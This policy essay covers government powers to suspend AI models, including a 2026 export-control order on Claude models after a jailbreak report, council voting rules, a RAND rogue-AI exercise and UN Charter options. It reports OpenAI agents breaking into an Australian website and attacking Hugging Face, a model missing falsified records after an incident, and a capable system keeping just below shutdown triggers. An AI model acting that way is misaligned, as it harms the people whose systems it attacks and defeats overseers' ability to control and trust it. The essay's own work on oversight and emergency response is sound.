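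Using a model over the internet is also unlikely to count as an export, since the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote access to software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

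The government could answer that access gives away some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on many of Claude's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument weak. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempts finished programs, even though determined engineers can likewise reconstruct source code from them. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face and suggests that the government might treat dangerous answers as controlled technology, but the letter restricted the models, not particular answers.

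Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to cancel the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which makes it less likely that a court will ever decide whether the order was legal. This is a common problem with short emergency measures, because they can end before anyone has tested their legality, and the next official can then cite them as precedent.

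Officials also issued the order without the consultation they carry out for ordinary licences. Kessler said that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve it. Skipping consultation is defensible for the first evening, but the restriction on Fable lasted more than two weeks, which left plenty of time for people who had not made the original decision to review it.

### What customers, allies and security teams lost

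Anthropic described Fable as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Public figures for the damage are hard to find, partly because Anthropic's other models stayed available and many customers could switch. Switching was not always simple, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to search for internal tools that still called the suspended models and to check whether a substitute met their contracts and any industry rules.

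The order was meant to protect computer systems, but it also took a powerful tool from the people defending them. Allied countries became less able to defend their networks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable. Officials who suspend a model because it is good at finding software flaws should consider the flaws that defenders will miss during the suspension.

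European politicians took the order as a warning about depending on American AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can cut off those who depend on it. If governments respond by building or buying models outside American control, future orders from Washington will reach fewer systems. The United States may therefore have made itself less able to act in a real emergency by using this power in response to a disputed jailbreak.

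### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable remained unavailable. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating over Mythos access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

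The conditions for this are unclear. Lutnick's letter of 26 June cited significant progress and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but gave no details. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic described these promises as partly a continuation of existing work, so outsiders cannot tell which of them, if any, the government demanded.

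Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre examined the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers did think the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why Fable had to stay offline until Anthropic replaced them.

The suspension was reversible in the most important sense, because Anthropic kept the weights and could restart both models. Stopping them took an evening, but bringing Fable back took more than 18 days. Fable also returned somewhat less useful, because the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests. Some of the delay might have been avoidable if the order had stated what Anthropic had to fix. The section "Carrying out the order, preserving evidence and restoring service" covers the general criteria for restarting a system.

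### A precaution, a mistake or an abuse

The best defence of the order is that officials had a credible warning about a very capable model that had been public for three days. They could not be sure that Friday that the jailbreak was minor, and Anthropic's assurance was not independent evidence. They asked for a voluntary withdrawal first, and senior officials described the export control as a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. Officials destroyed nothing, restored some access in two weeks and got a better safeguard.

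That is a reason for a short suspension while somebody ran the tests, perhaps over the weekend, but not for keeping the models off after the tests could have been finished. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, its industry could release almost nothing, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. This is a strong objection to the standard the government seemed to apply, but a jailbreak that let anybody attack power grids would clearly justify stopping the model.

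The suspicion of abuse arose because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in 2026, after a quarrel over military uses of Claude. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, treated the June order as proof that he had been right. Sacks denied any connection, and several facts support him. The warning came from an investor in Anthropic, the NSA reviewed it, and the administration also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. The public evidence fits an overreaction better than a plan to punish Anthropic. Still, the earlier quarrel may well have made officials less patient, and without published criteria nobody can show that another company would have been treated the same way.

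A government can also abuse an emergency power without issuing another order. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order had created a licensing regime in all but name, because companies would now avoid antagonizing the White House. In June the president had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with the government before release. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer take part, Kessler replied that companies now knew it had tools to limit their models' distribution. That threat makes participation less voluntary, and an official could also use it to obtain concessions unrelated to safety.

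Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less open with the government about their models. That would be particularly harmful if a developer lost control of a model, because the developer usually sees the first signs. A company that expects a worldwide shutdown after reporting a small problem has a good reason to investigate privately for another week before reporting it.

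### The courts and the supply-chain designation

The two rulings in the older dispute show how judges treat claims of urgency, although neither concerned the June order. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label that normally suggests a danger of spying or sabotage. The Pentagon then applied the label under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

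Anthropic won the first case on 27 August. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The government's only written justification for its three measures was a four-page memorandum, completed after two of them had been taken. The government warned there that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government no longer argued otherwise. No one had asked Anthropic about this beforehand, though the company could have cleared it up at once.

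The court accepted that a government may sometimes act first and hear objections later, for example to freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before the group moves it. But officials must show a particular need for haste, and here they had shown none. Anthropic won most of its claims and lost a few, including one about the separation of powers.

The government won the second case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the law concerns a company's conduct, not its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court also rejected Anthropic's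 free-speech and due-process claims. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases, so contractors that use Claude in Pentagon work remain exposed.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

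A developer facing an emergency order could therefore meet a judge who demands proof of urgency or one who defers to the government. Deference seems more likely in the first days. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In an AI emergency, a court would have to weigh much the same harms, with even less time to examine the evidence.

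The dispute also shows that governments want contradictory things from developers. The Pentagon treated Anthropic's supposed ability to switch off Claude as a security risk, while the AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to have that ability. A statute should specify who may use the switch on military systems and state that having a legally required switch is not evidence of disloyalty.

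### Safeguards against misuse of the power

On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) what evidence was behind the order, what the criteria were for lifting it and whether officials had judged other models by the same standard. Two of the four, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, later sponsored the rival bills discussed in "Legal powers to order a shutdown". Lieu's bill would probably not have applied in June, because none of its four triggers covers a jailbreak that has not yet led to serious harm. Safeguards written only for loss of control would still let officials use export controls without set criteria.

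Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process for such decisions. Amodei had called for something similar days before the order. He would let the government block a model that independent assessment found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. Mayer Brown suggests the Commerce Department could publish a control that applies to every developer, based on technical thresholds. A published control would be fairer than private letters, but it would take longer to write and might miss a danger nobody had thought to measure.

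Anthropic has started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The June jailbreak would have scored low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right. The scale would help officials tell minor jailbreaks from emergencies, though the companies that sell the models should not be the only ones to set the scores.

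Secrecy is the hardest part to regulate, because evidence about a jailbreak can help attackers. In this case secrecy protected very little, since by the evening of 12 June Anthropic had already read what it believed was the report behind the order. Officials could have attached the report to the letter. When evidence is sensitive, they could show it to a few cleared engineers at the company and to an independent tester, who would run the same test on comparable models and report the results within days. Officials could then publish a summary once the developer had fixed the flaw. These steps would not have delayed the shutdown, and they might have ended it much sooner.

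## How a national security council would decide

In June 2026 the Commerce Department could take two Claude models offline without the approval of the State, Defense or Energy departments. If a suspect AI system were already spreading, a government would probably want more people involved, because its decision could affect hospitals, the power grid and relations with China all at once. In the United States they would meet in the National Security Council or one of its committees, and in Britain in an emergency committee of ministers. The rules of such a meeting partly determine which mistake its members are likely to make.

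### Washington

The National Security Council includes the president, the vice president and senior cabinet members. It advises the president, who chairs it and makes the decisions. Under the Trump administration's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), the Principals Committee, a cabinet-level meeting chaired by the National Security Advisor, does much of the preparation. Harvard's Belfer Center describes a process in which options go up to the president and decisions go down to the departments.

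The Principals Committee can settle a matter that doesn't need the president if every voting member present supports the same option or abstains. A single formal objection sends the matter to the full council. Members vote separately on whether the president needs to be involved, and one yes vote is enough. The principals can also act without the president where a statute or the president has already given one of them the power to decide.

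The membership list is a poor fit for an AI emergency. It omits the Secretary of Commerce, whose department tests AI models for the government and issued the June order. The Secretary of Homeland Security, who would give the orders under the AI Kill Switch Act, is a member only when the council meets as the Homeland Security Council. The National Security Advisor can invite both, but in the middle of the night it is easy to forget someone who is not a standing member.

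### London

Britain handles the first phase of a serious crisis through COBR, a Cabinet committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. It has no fixed membership, the prime minister or another senior minister usually chairs it, and its decisions bind the whole government. The Prime Minister's Office decides whether to activate it. The UK government's crisis manual, *The Amber Book* (2025), advises activating COBR when in doubt, since officials can stand it down later. This is sensible because a needless meeting does far less harm than a needless shutdown. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in a crisis* cites a review of the 2007 floods, which found the response better coordinated in July, when COBR was active, than in June, when it was not.

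On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the committee is meant to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. COBR would presumably still handle the first hours of an emergency. The new committee could help most by deciding in advance which department leads. If an escaped AI agent attacked power stations, responsibility could plausibly fall to the ministers for technology, energy or security, and they should not have to argue over who leads during the emergency.

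### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation.

Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of whom had served at the most senior level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group came from government, while nine of the 12 players in the third were junior analysts.

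The players first learned that a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted much of the country. Similar attacks were being reported around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, intelligence confirmed that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

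The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. If, to use invented figures, the players put the chance of a rogue AI at 50%, China at 30% and terrorists at 20%, a response designed for the most likely culprit would still be wrong half the time. Wrongly blaming China could also ruin the cooperation they might need later.

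The players therefore looked for measures worth taking whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" responses. They proposed to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Isolating a data centre makes sense against any of the three culprits, but "no-regret" is a slightly too generous name for it, because it would harm customers needlessly if the data centre was never compromised.

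In all four runs, players wanted to shut down the riskiest machines but doubted the government could. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They would also have needed help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. They did not know how much harm their own emergency measures would do. They said the United States had neither a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems nor the means to carry one out.

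Fear of another attack made the players more willing to take aggressive and disruptive action. In the second half, their ideas for fighting the agents ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer, one of the exercise's authors, considers unreliable. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves. Some players saw this as civil defence, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

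### How much the exercise can show

An exercise like this is a good way to discover missing plans or tools, because players try to use them and can't, but it gives a poor estimate of how often a real council would make the right decision. RAND ran it only four times and adjusted the scenario between runs. Its analysts identified the main issues from notes, and they mostly report which issues came up, not how many players favoured each option. Smith and colleagues call the result an initial view.

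Players also learn about only one kind of mistake, acting too late, because the attack in the story is real, it gets worse, and they eventually find out who did it. Real officials may never find out. Players who rehearse only genuine threats could conclude that they should always have acted sooner. In some runs, the second half should reveal that the alarm was false, as it was at NORAD in 1979. Future runs may give players a quick way to attribute the attack, which would at least test whether better information leads to better decisions.

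Other exercises involve more people but different dangers. Another *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs, with 119 participants, of an exercise about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. In that scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Both scenarios begin with people misusing AI, so they offer little evidence of how ministers would treat a system that nobody controls.

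### Earlier proposals for a plan

Researchers had already proposed much of what the RAND players lacked. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended a federal AI emergency unit, written plans with triggers for activating them, regular drills and a clearer division of responsibilities. It also recommended that officials regularly interview developers' staff and place auditors inside AI companies, much as nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants.

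In one of their scenarios, a model speeds up AI research until its developer can no longer control it. In the first 48 hours, they would have the government halt the model's development, secure its weights, and convene AI and security experts. Halting development before convening the experts is the right order, provided the halt is reversible. But American officials may not have the legal power to order a halt, and 48 hours would be far too long if the model had already escaped.

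CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) proposes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, coordinate the government's work on AI risks. It also proposes a working group led jointly by the National Security Council and the White House science office, contingency plans, exercises with companies, and a review after each incident. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, based on an exercise held with the office that supports Canada's prime minister, urges governments to start work immediately on the most challenging scenarios. Ministers must also agree on how they will decide when a plan doesn't fit the facts.

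### One decision-maker or several

President Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press (*UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). A single decision-maker acts quickly, and everyone knows whom to hold responsible. But nobody can correct that person's mistake, and a hostile system would need to deceive only one person.

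Suppose three officials judge the evidence independently, and each is wrong 10% of the time, whether the system is harmless or dangerous. How often the group is wrong depends heavily on the rule for combining their votes.

| Who must agree to destroy the system | Harmless system destroyed | Dangerous system spared |
|---|---|---|
| One official, deciding alone | 10% | 10% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
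| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any one of the three | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring all three officials to consent reduces false alarms, but it increases missed threats and takes longer. If each official independently has an 80% chance of being reached within half an hour, the chance of reaching all three in that time is only 51%. A council could therefore let any one of them order a short suspension but require all three to approve any destruction.

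These figures assume that the three officials judge independently. If they all rely on the same briefing, and it is wrong 10% of the time, they will be wrong 10% of the time under every rule. Having different sources and responsibilities would help. For example, one official might represent the intelligence agencies and another the hospitals that use the system.

The American rules combine the two approaches. The Principals Committee needs consensus, but an objection only sends the decision to the National Security Council, whose chair, the president, can decide alone. The objection therefore delays the decision, which makes a missed threat more likely, but it also gives the president a chance to catch a false alarm.

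Haste also causes errors. During the pandemic, the British government launched its Bounce Back Loan scheme for businesses within two weeks of the first proposal and assessed the risk of fraud only after lending had begun. According to the Institute for Government, official estimates put the cost of that mistake at £3.3 billion to £7.7 billion. Someone on the council should be responsible for asking which check it is about to skip and how many minutes the check would take.

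### Authority given in advance

Pre-delegated authority is permission given in advance for a named official to act when stated conditions are met. The Trump administration's rules leave room for it, because the principals can decide matters that the president has delegated to one of them. The Amber Book also describes thresholds agreed in advance, but reaching one triggers advice to hold a COBR meeting, not action against the cause of the crisis.

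Waiting for fresh approval increases the chance of missing a threat. In the Amber Book's sample timetable for the second day of a crisis, ministers meet seven hours after the support staff begin work. An agent that reached a new server every ten minutes would reach another 42 in that time. COBR can meet much faster at the start of a crisis, and around the clock if necessary, but finding and briefing ministers still takes time.

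Officials who can act without approval are more likely to act on false alarms. Suppose the stated conditions are met ten times in a year and only one case is real. An official with pre-delegated authority suspends all ten systems. A council that takes three hours over each case might spare seven of the nine harmless ones, but in the real case the agent reaches 18 more servers during the delay. The extra false alarms are probably worth accepting for a suspension that lasts a few hours, but they are not worth accepting for the destruction of a data centre.

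Like the permission given to a developer's on-duty officer, the official's permission should cover only reversible measures and apply only after specific events, such as an agent creating administrator accounts at a second company. It should expire after a fixed time, perhaps 12 hours, unless the council renews it, and the official should have to notify the council at once. The official also needs to be free to wake the council on suspicion alone, because a capable system that learned the conditions might stay just short of meeting them.

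An American president can delegate only powers the law already provides. For now, the president could authorize an official in advance to disconnect the federal government's own AI systems and to ask companies to stop theirs, but probably not to order companies to stop them.

### Who explains the system to the council

The engineers who understand a suspect system best usually work for the company that built it. CNAS notes that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies, and several RAND players expected to need those companies' help. The Associated Press reports that the American testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute.

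A council that relies on the developer is more likely to miss a threat. The company has a financial interest, and its staff may also sincerely trust a model they have worked with for months. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's responders let a test continue after its agents had begun to misbehave. Relying on outsiders can lead to false alarms, because they may not know what is normal for the system. American officials acted on Amazon's warning about Claude before anyone had established publicly that less capable models could find the same software flaws.

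The council should ask the developer's engineers where the model runs and how to stop it, but have an independent body judge how dangerous it is. That body needs security clearances, working contacts and access to the company's records before an emergency. Auditors stationed inside the companies would have a head start, though after a few years they may come to share the company's views.

Britain has a model for this in the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which gives COBR independent scientific advice and leaves the decisions to ministers. The government's chief scientific adviser can convene it before a crisis begins, as happened in 2024 over bird flu in American livestock. For AI, much of the expertise would come from the AI Security Institute, which wrote to Burnham in November about the growing risks. Burnham also telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ministers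 can use such calls to find out what a company knows, but they should remember that its chief executive has a stake in the answer.

The institute told Burnham it was highly uncertain but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* adds that the institute had no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. That is an honest way to advise on policy, but ministers who must decide tonight about one system also need a range of probabilities. Even a wide range may be enough to justify a suspension.

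### Recording dissent

The Principals Committee records every vote, and the council's staff must report members' disagreements to the president accurately. A member who thinks the minutes are wrong has three business days to object in writing, and can eventually appeal to the White House chief of staff. COBR's minutes record the main points of discussion and the chair's summary of the conclusions, but the secretariat does not circulate them to attendees. It issues the agreed actions quickly, sometimes on a screen during the meeting.

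The British practice helps departments act together without delay. But a minister with doubts may keep quiet once the chair's view is clear, so the council is more likely to make whichever error the chair leans toward. The American practice exposes disagreement but may push cautious members toward acting, because a member who voted against a shutdown the night before a disaster would find that vote very hard to explain, while no single member would be embarrassed by a needless shutdown that everyone supported.

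Members could reduce both problems by writing down their estimates before anyone speaks. Suppose three advisers put the probability of a real threat at 10%, 15% and 80%. The average is 35%, but the reason one of them said 80% matters much more. That adviser may have seen a report that the others have not, or may be imagining a different kind of threat. The record should include each objector's reason and the evidence that would change their mind, so that the next shift knows what to look for. Non-voting advisers should submit estimates too. In Washington they include the Director of National Intelligence, who may have the best information.

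### When the council's own tools are compromised

Players in one run of Robot Insurgency pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials could not trust their normal communication channels. The Amber Book provides for moving to a backup site if officials cannot use the main one, but the move gives little protection if the backup site's telephones and screens depend on the same network.

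A forged report of an attack could make the council shut down a harmless system, and a forged all-clear could make it spare a dangerous one. Demanding proof of every message guards against forgery but slows the council down, which makes missed threats more likely. A reasonable compromise is to verify orders more strictly the harder they are to reverse. An operator might suspend a system after calling back on a number agreed in advance, but destroy equipment only after two people have confirmed the order in person.

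If the operator cannot reach the council, pre-delegated authority should cover only suspension. Loss of contact alone should not trigger the suspension, because anyone who could jam a telephone line could then switch off a hospital's AI service.

AI-written advice is harder to guard against because officials may not notice that they are relying on it. An analyst with 17,000 log entries and an hour to read them will probably ask a model for a summary. If that model is the suspect system, or is closely related to it, the summary might leave out the entries that matter. After the July incident, outside investigators used a model that had taken part in the incident to search for falsified records, and it missed some. Banning AI from the council's work would also be unsafe. People might take days to read the same logs, and some players in every RAND run thought that defending against AI-enabled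 attacks would require AI.

Every paper that reaches ministers should state which AI model helped write it. Analysts should use at least two models from developers other than the developer of the suspect system, and a person should check the decisive entries against the original records. Analysts should also test the models beforehand on real attack logs, because the safety filters of leading commercial models blocked Hugging Face's investigators in July.

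### The first hour

A COBR agenda typically covers the situation, the response and public communication. For a suspect AI system, the council should spend most of the first hour on four questions. The first half of the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which 26 people have died and nobody knows who is responsible, is a useful test of these questions.

1. **What is known?** Officials should have a single page that separates what somebody has observed from what somebody has inferred, and notes which records the suspect system could have altered. In the scenario, the deaths and the affected makes of vehicle are observations, while China's involvement is a guess. Someone should also confirm that no drill is under way.

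2. **Which reversible measure should the council take now?** It should compare at least two with doing nothing, and hear from someone who speaks for the people each would harm. Manufacturers might be able to park the affected vehicles, except for ambulances, while utilities run their pumps by hand. Britain did something similar in November 2026, when a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that the government took services offline as a precaution while benefit payments continued. It did so before anyone had identified the attacker.

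3. **What evidence would change the decision?** The council should write down what would make it lift the measure, what would make it go further, who is looking for that evidence, and what it will do if they find nothing. In the earlier worked example, the probability of a real threat was 46%, and immediate destruction became the best choice above about 73%. A finding about three times as likely from a dangerous system as from a harmless one would be enough to cross that line. To fall below the 1.4% at which suspension stopped being worthwhile, the council would need evidence about 60 times as likely from a harmless system. It should therefore expect a suspension to outlast the first round of evidence, and start arranging substitutes for the people who depend on the system.

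4. **When will the council meet again?** The next meeting should take place when the evidence is due, or earlier if something specific happens, such as an attack at a second site or signs that someone has tampered with the logs. The Institute for Government's *COBR (COBRA)* quotes a former home secretary, Charles Clarke, who warned that these meetings can take up the energy of key operational people. If the engineers need four hours to search for copies, hourly briefings will only slow them down. The suspension should come up for renewal at that meeting, so that it cannot continue simply because nobody remembered to end it.

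## The UN Security Council and action across borders

A national council can give orders only in its own country. In September 2026, news emerged that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website. 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the government months after the break-in, in a message to a general email address. If the agent had still been attacking, Australian ministers could have blocked its traffic or taken the website offline. To stop the agent itself, they would have needed help from OpenAI or from officials in the country where it was running.

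If the developer is abroad but cooperative, a phone call may be enough, because the developer can shut down every copy it runs itself. Copies on other people's machines are harder to stop, because each host country has to act. If ten countries host copies and each independently has a 90% chance of shutting its copies down within a day, the chance that all ten do so is about 35%.

A government can agree to stop an AI system on its own territory or invite other states to help. International law becomes difficult when that government refuses, cannot act, or does not believe the system is dangerous.

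### What the UN Charter allows

The UN Security Council has 15 members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its decisions can bind every UN member. Before it uses its strongest powers, it must determine under Article 39 of the United Nations' *Chapter VII* that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) describes the Council's determination that one exists as political rather than strictly legal, and notes that in 2014 the Council found the Ebola outbreak in Africa to be such a threat. An AI system that was spreading across borders and attacking hospitals would seem to qualify at least as easily as that outbreak. The Council would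 not need to show that a government was responsible, which would help while the facts were still unclear.

| Article | What the Council can do | Possible use against a suspect AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Investigate a dispute or a situation that might cause one | Ask experts to examine the logs |
| 40 | Call for provisional measures while it considers the case | Call on the host country to suspend the system for a few days |
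| 41 | Order measures that do not involve armed force | Make all countries cut their connections to a data centre or stop supplying it with chips |
| 42 | Authorise force if other measures are or would be inadequate | Authorise a strike on the data centre |

Provisional measures under Article 40 are the closest thing in the Charter to a suspension. They do not affect anyone's rights or claims, so a host government could comply without admitting that the system was dangerous or that the government had done anything wrong.

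Article 41 mentions interrupting "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", and some lawyers read the last phrase as covering computer networks. Article 42 refers to air, sea and land forces, but Security Council Report notes an argument that the article's purpose would also allow forcible action by cyber means. That reading would be useful against an AI system, because disabling its copies through the network would probably harm fewer people than bombing the building that houses them.

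Under Article 27, a substantive resolution needs nine votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it, though an abstention does not block it. Procedural decisions also need nine votes but cannot be vetoed, so a permanent member cannot prevent a meeting on its own.

### When the system runs in a permanent member's data centres

Suppose AI agents running in American data centres have broken into hospital computer systems in a dozen countries. The developer blames a criminal gang that hijacked a few accounts, and the US government believes it. Brazil asks the Council to call for a 72-hour suspension of the agents. The draft resolution gets fourteen votes but fails because the United States vetoes it. A Chinese veto would have the same effect if the data centres were in China.

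The Charter offers a partial remedy by requiring a country that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, which includes investigations under Article 34. But the United States could deny that there was a dispute, and Council members have often ignored the abstention rule. Even if a recommendation for peaceful settlement passed, it would not bind the United States. After a veto, the General Assembly is supposed to hold a debate within ten working days, but that is too slow for a system that is still spreading, and the Assembly can also only recommend action.

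A meeting could still help, because the host government may know less than the victims. In July 2026 OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the American government could hardly have learned it from OpenAI sooner. A host government also has good reason to stop an out-of-control system, because its own networks are probably at risk.

The veto matters most when the host thinks the alarm is false, considers the system too valuable to stop, or suspects that rivals are exaggerating the danger to slow it down. The veto prevents frightened governments from responding to a false alarm by closing infrastructure that many people depend on, but if the alarm is real, the veto lets one government's mistake put everyone else at risk.

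### When the system runs elsewhere

Now suppose the copies are in a commercial data centre in a country with no permanent seat. Its government earns a lot from the centre and doubts the reports. The Council could call for a suspension under Article 40. If the government refused, the Council could order every country to cut its connections to the building. It could authorise force only if that failed or clearly would fail. The host could not veto any of this, even if it held one of the ten elected seats.

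Security Council action is easier when the target is outside the five permanent members' territory, but it is still far from certain because any of the five might veto it. The data centre could belong to an American company, the model could be Chinese, or Russia could object to the precedent of the Council shutting down computers.

The Council's speed depends on how clear the facts are. On 2 August 1990, within hours of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, it invoked Articles 39 and 40 and demanded that Iraq withdraw. It called the West African Ebola outbreak a threat to the peace about six months after the first reports. An AI emergency would probably spread more like Ebola than an invasion, and the Council would have far less time to deal with it. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* observes that the Council was designed for identifiable actors and attributable conduct,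 and that the implications of AI for Article 39 remain underdeveloped.

### What the Council has done about AI

The Council's work on AI has consisted mostly of meetings. Britain organised the first formal one in July 2023, the United States another in December 2024, and South Korea the first open debate in September 2025. By March 2026 the Council had agreed on only one text devoted to technology, an October 2024 statement in which it promised to take scientific advances into account more systematically. According to Security Council Report, earlier drafts apparently mentioned expert advice and regular reporting by the Secretary-General, but members removed both.

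On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and a co-founder of Hugging Face addressed the UN Security Council. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, told its members that they faced a threat none of them could contain alone, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that he also called for licensing of the most advanced AI.

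The members disagreed on what to do. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global regulation and argued that governments cannot effectively regulate a technology they do not yet fully understand. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger rules, crisis management and international cooperation. A year earlier, Russia had questioned whether AI as a general subject belonged before the Council.

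Kratsios's argument is stronger against permanent rules than against an emergency procedure. Governments can agree on whom to call when an AI system attacks a hospital, even if they do not fully understand the system. Still, these positions make a new Council body for AI unlikely. The NYU centre instead recommends adapting existing tools, with regular briefings on AI and a clearer idea of when AI could threaten the peace.

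Experience with cyberattacks suggests that governments may also hesitate to use the Council. In 2020 Georgia wrote to the Council about a large cyberattack but did not formally request a meeting. Members discussed the attack in private without a formal outcome. Estonia, Britain and the United States then publicly blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied responsibility. Governments that report such attacks rarely invoke Article 39, perhaps because they would then have to prove who was responsible or explain why they were not responding more forcefully.

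### Deterrence by sabotage

If the Council is blocked, governments may rely on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that countries will deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

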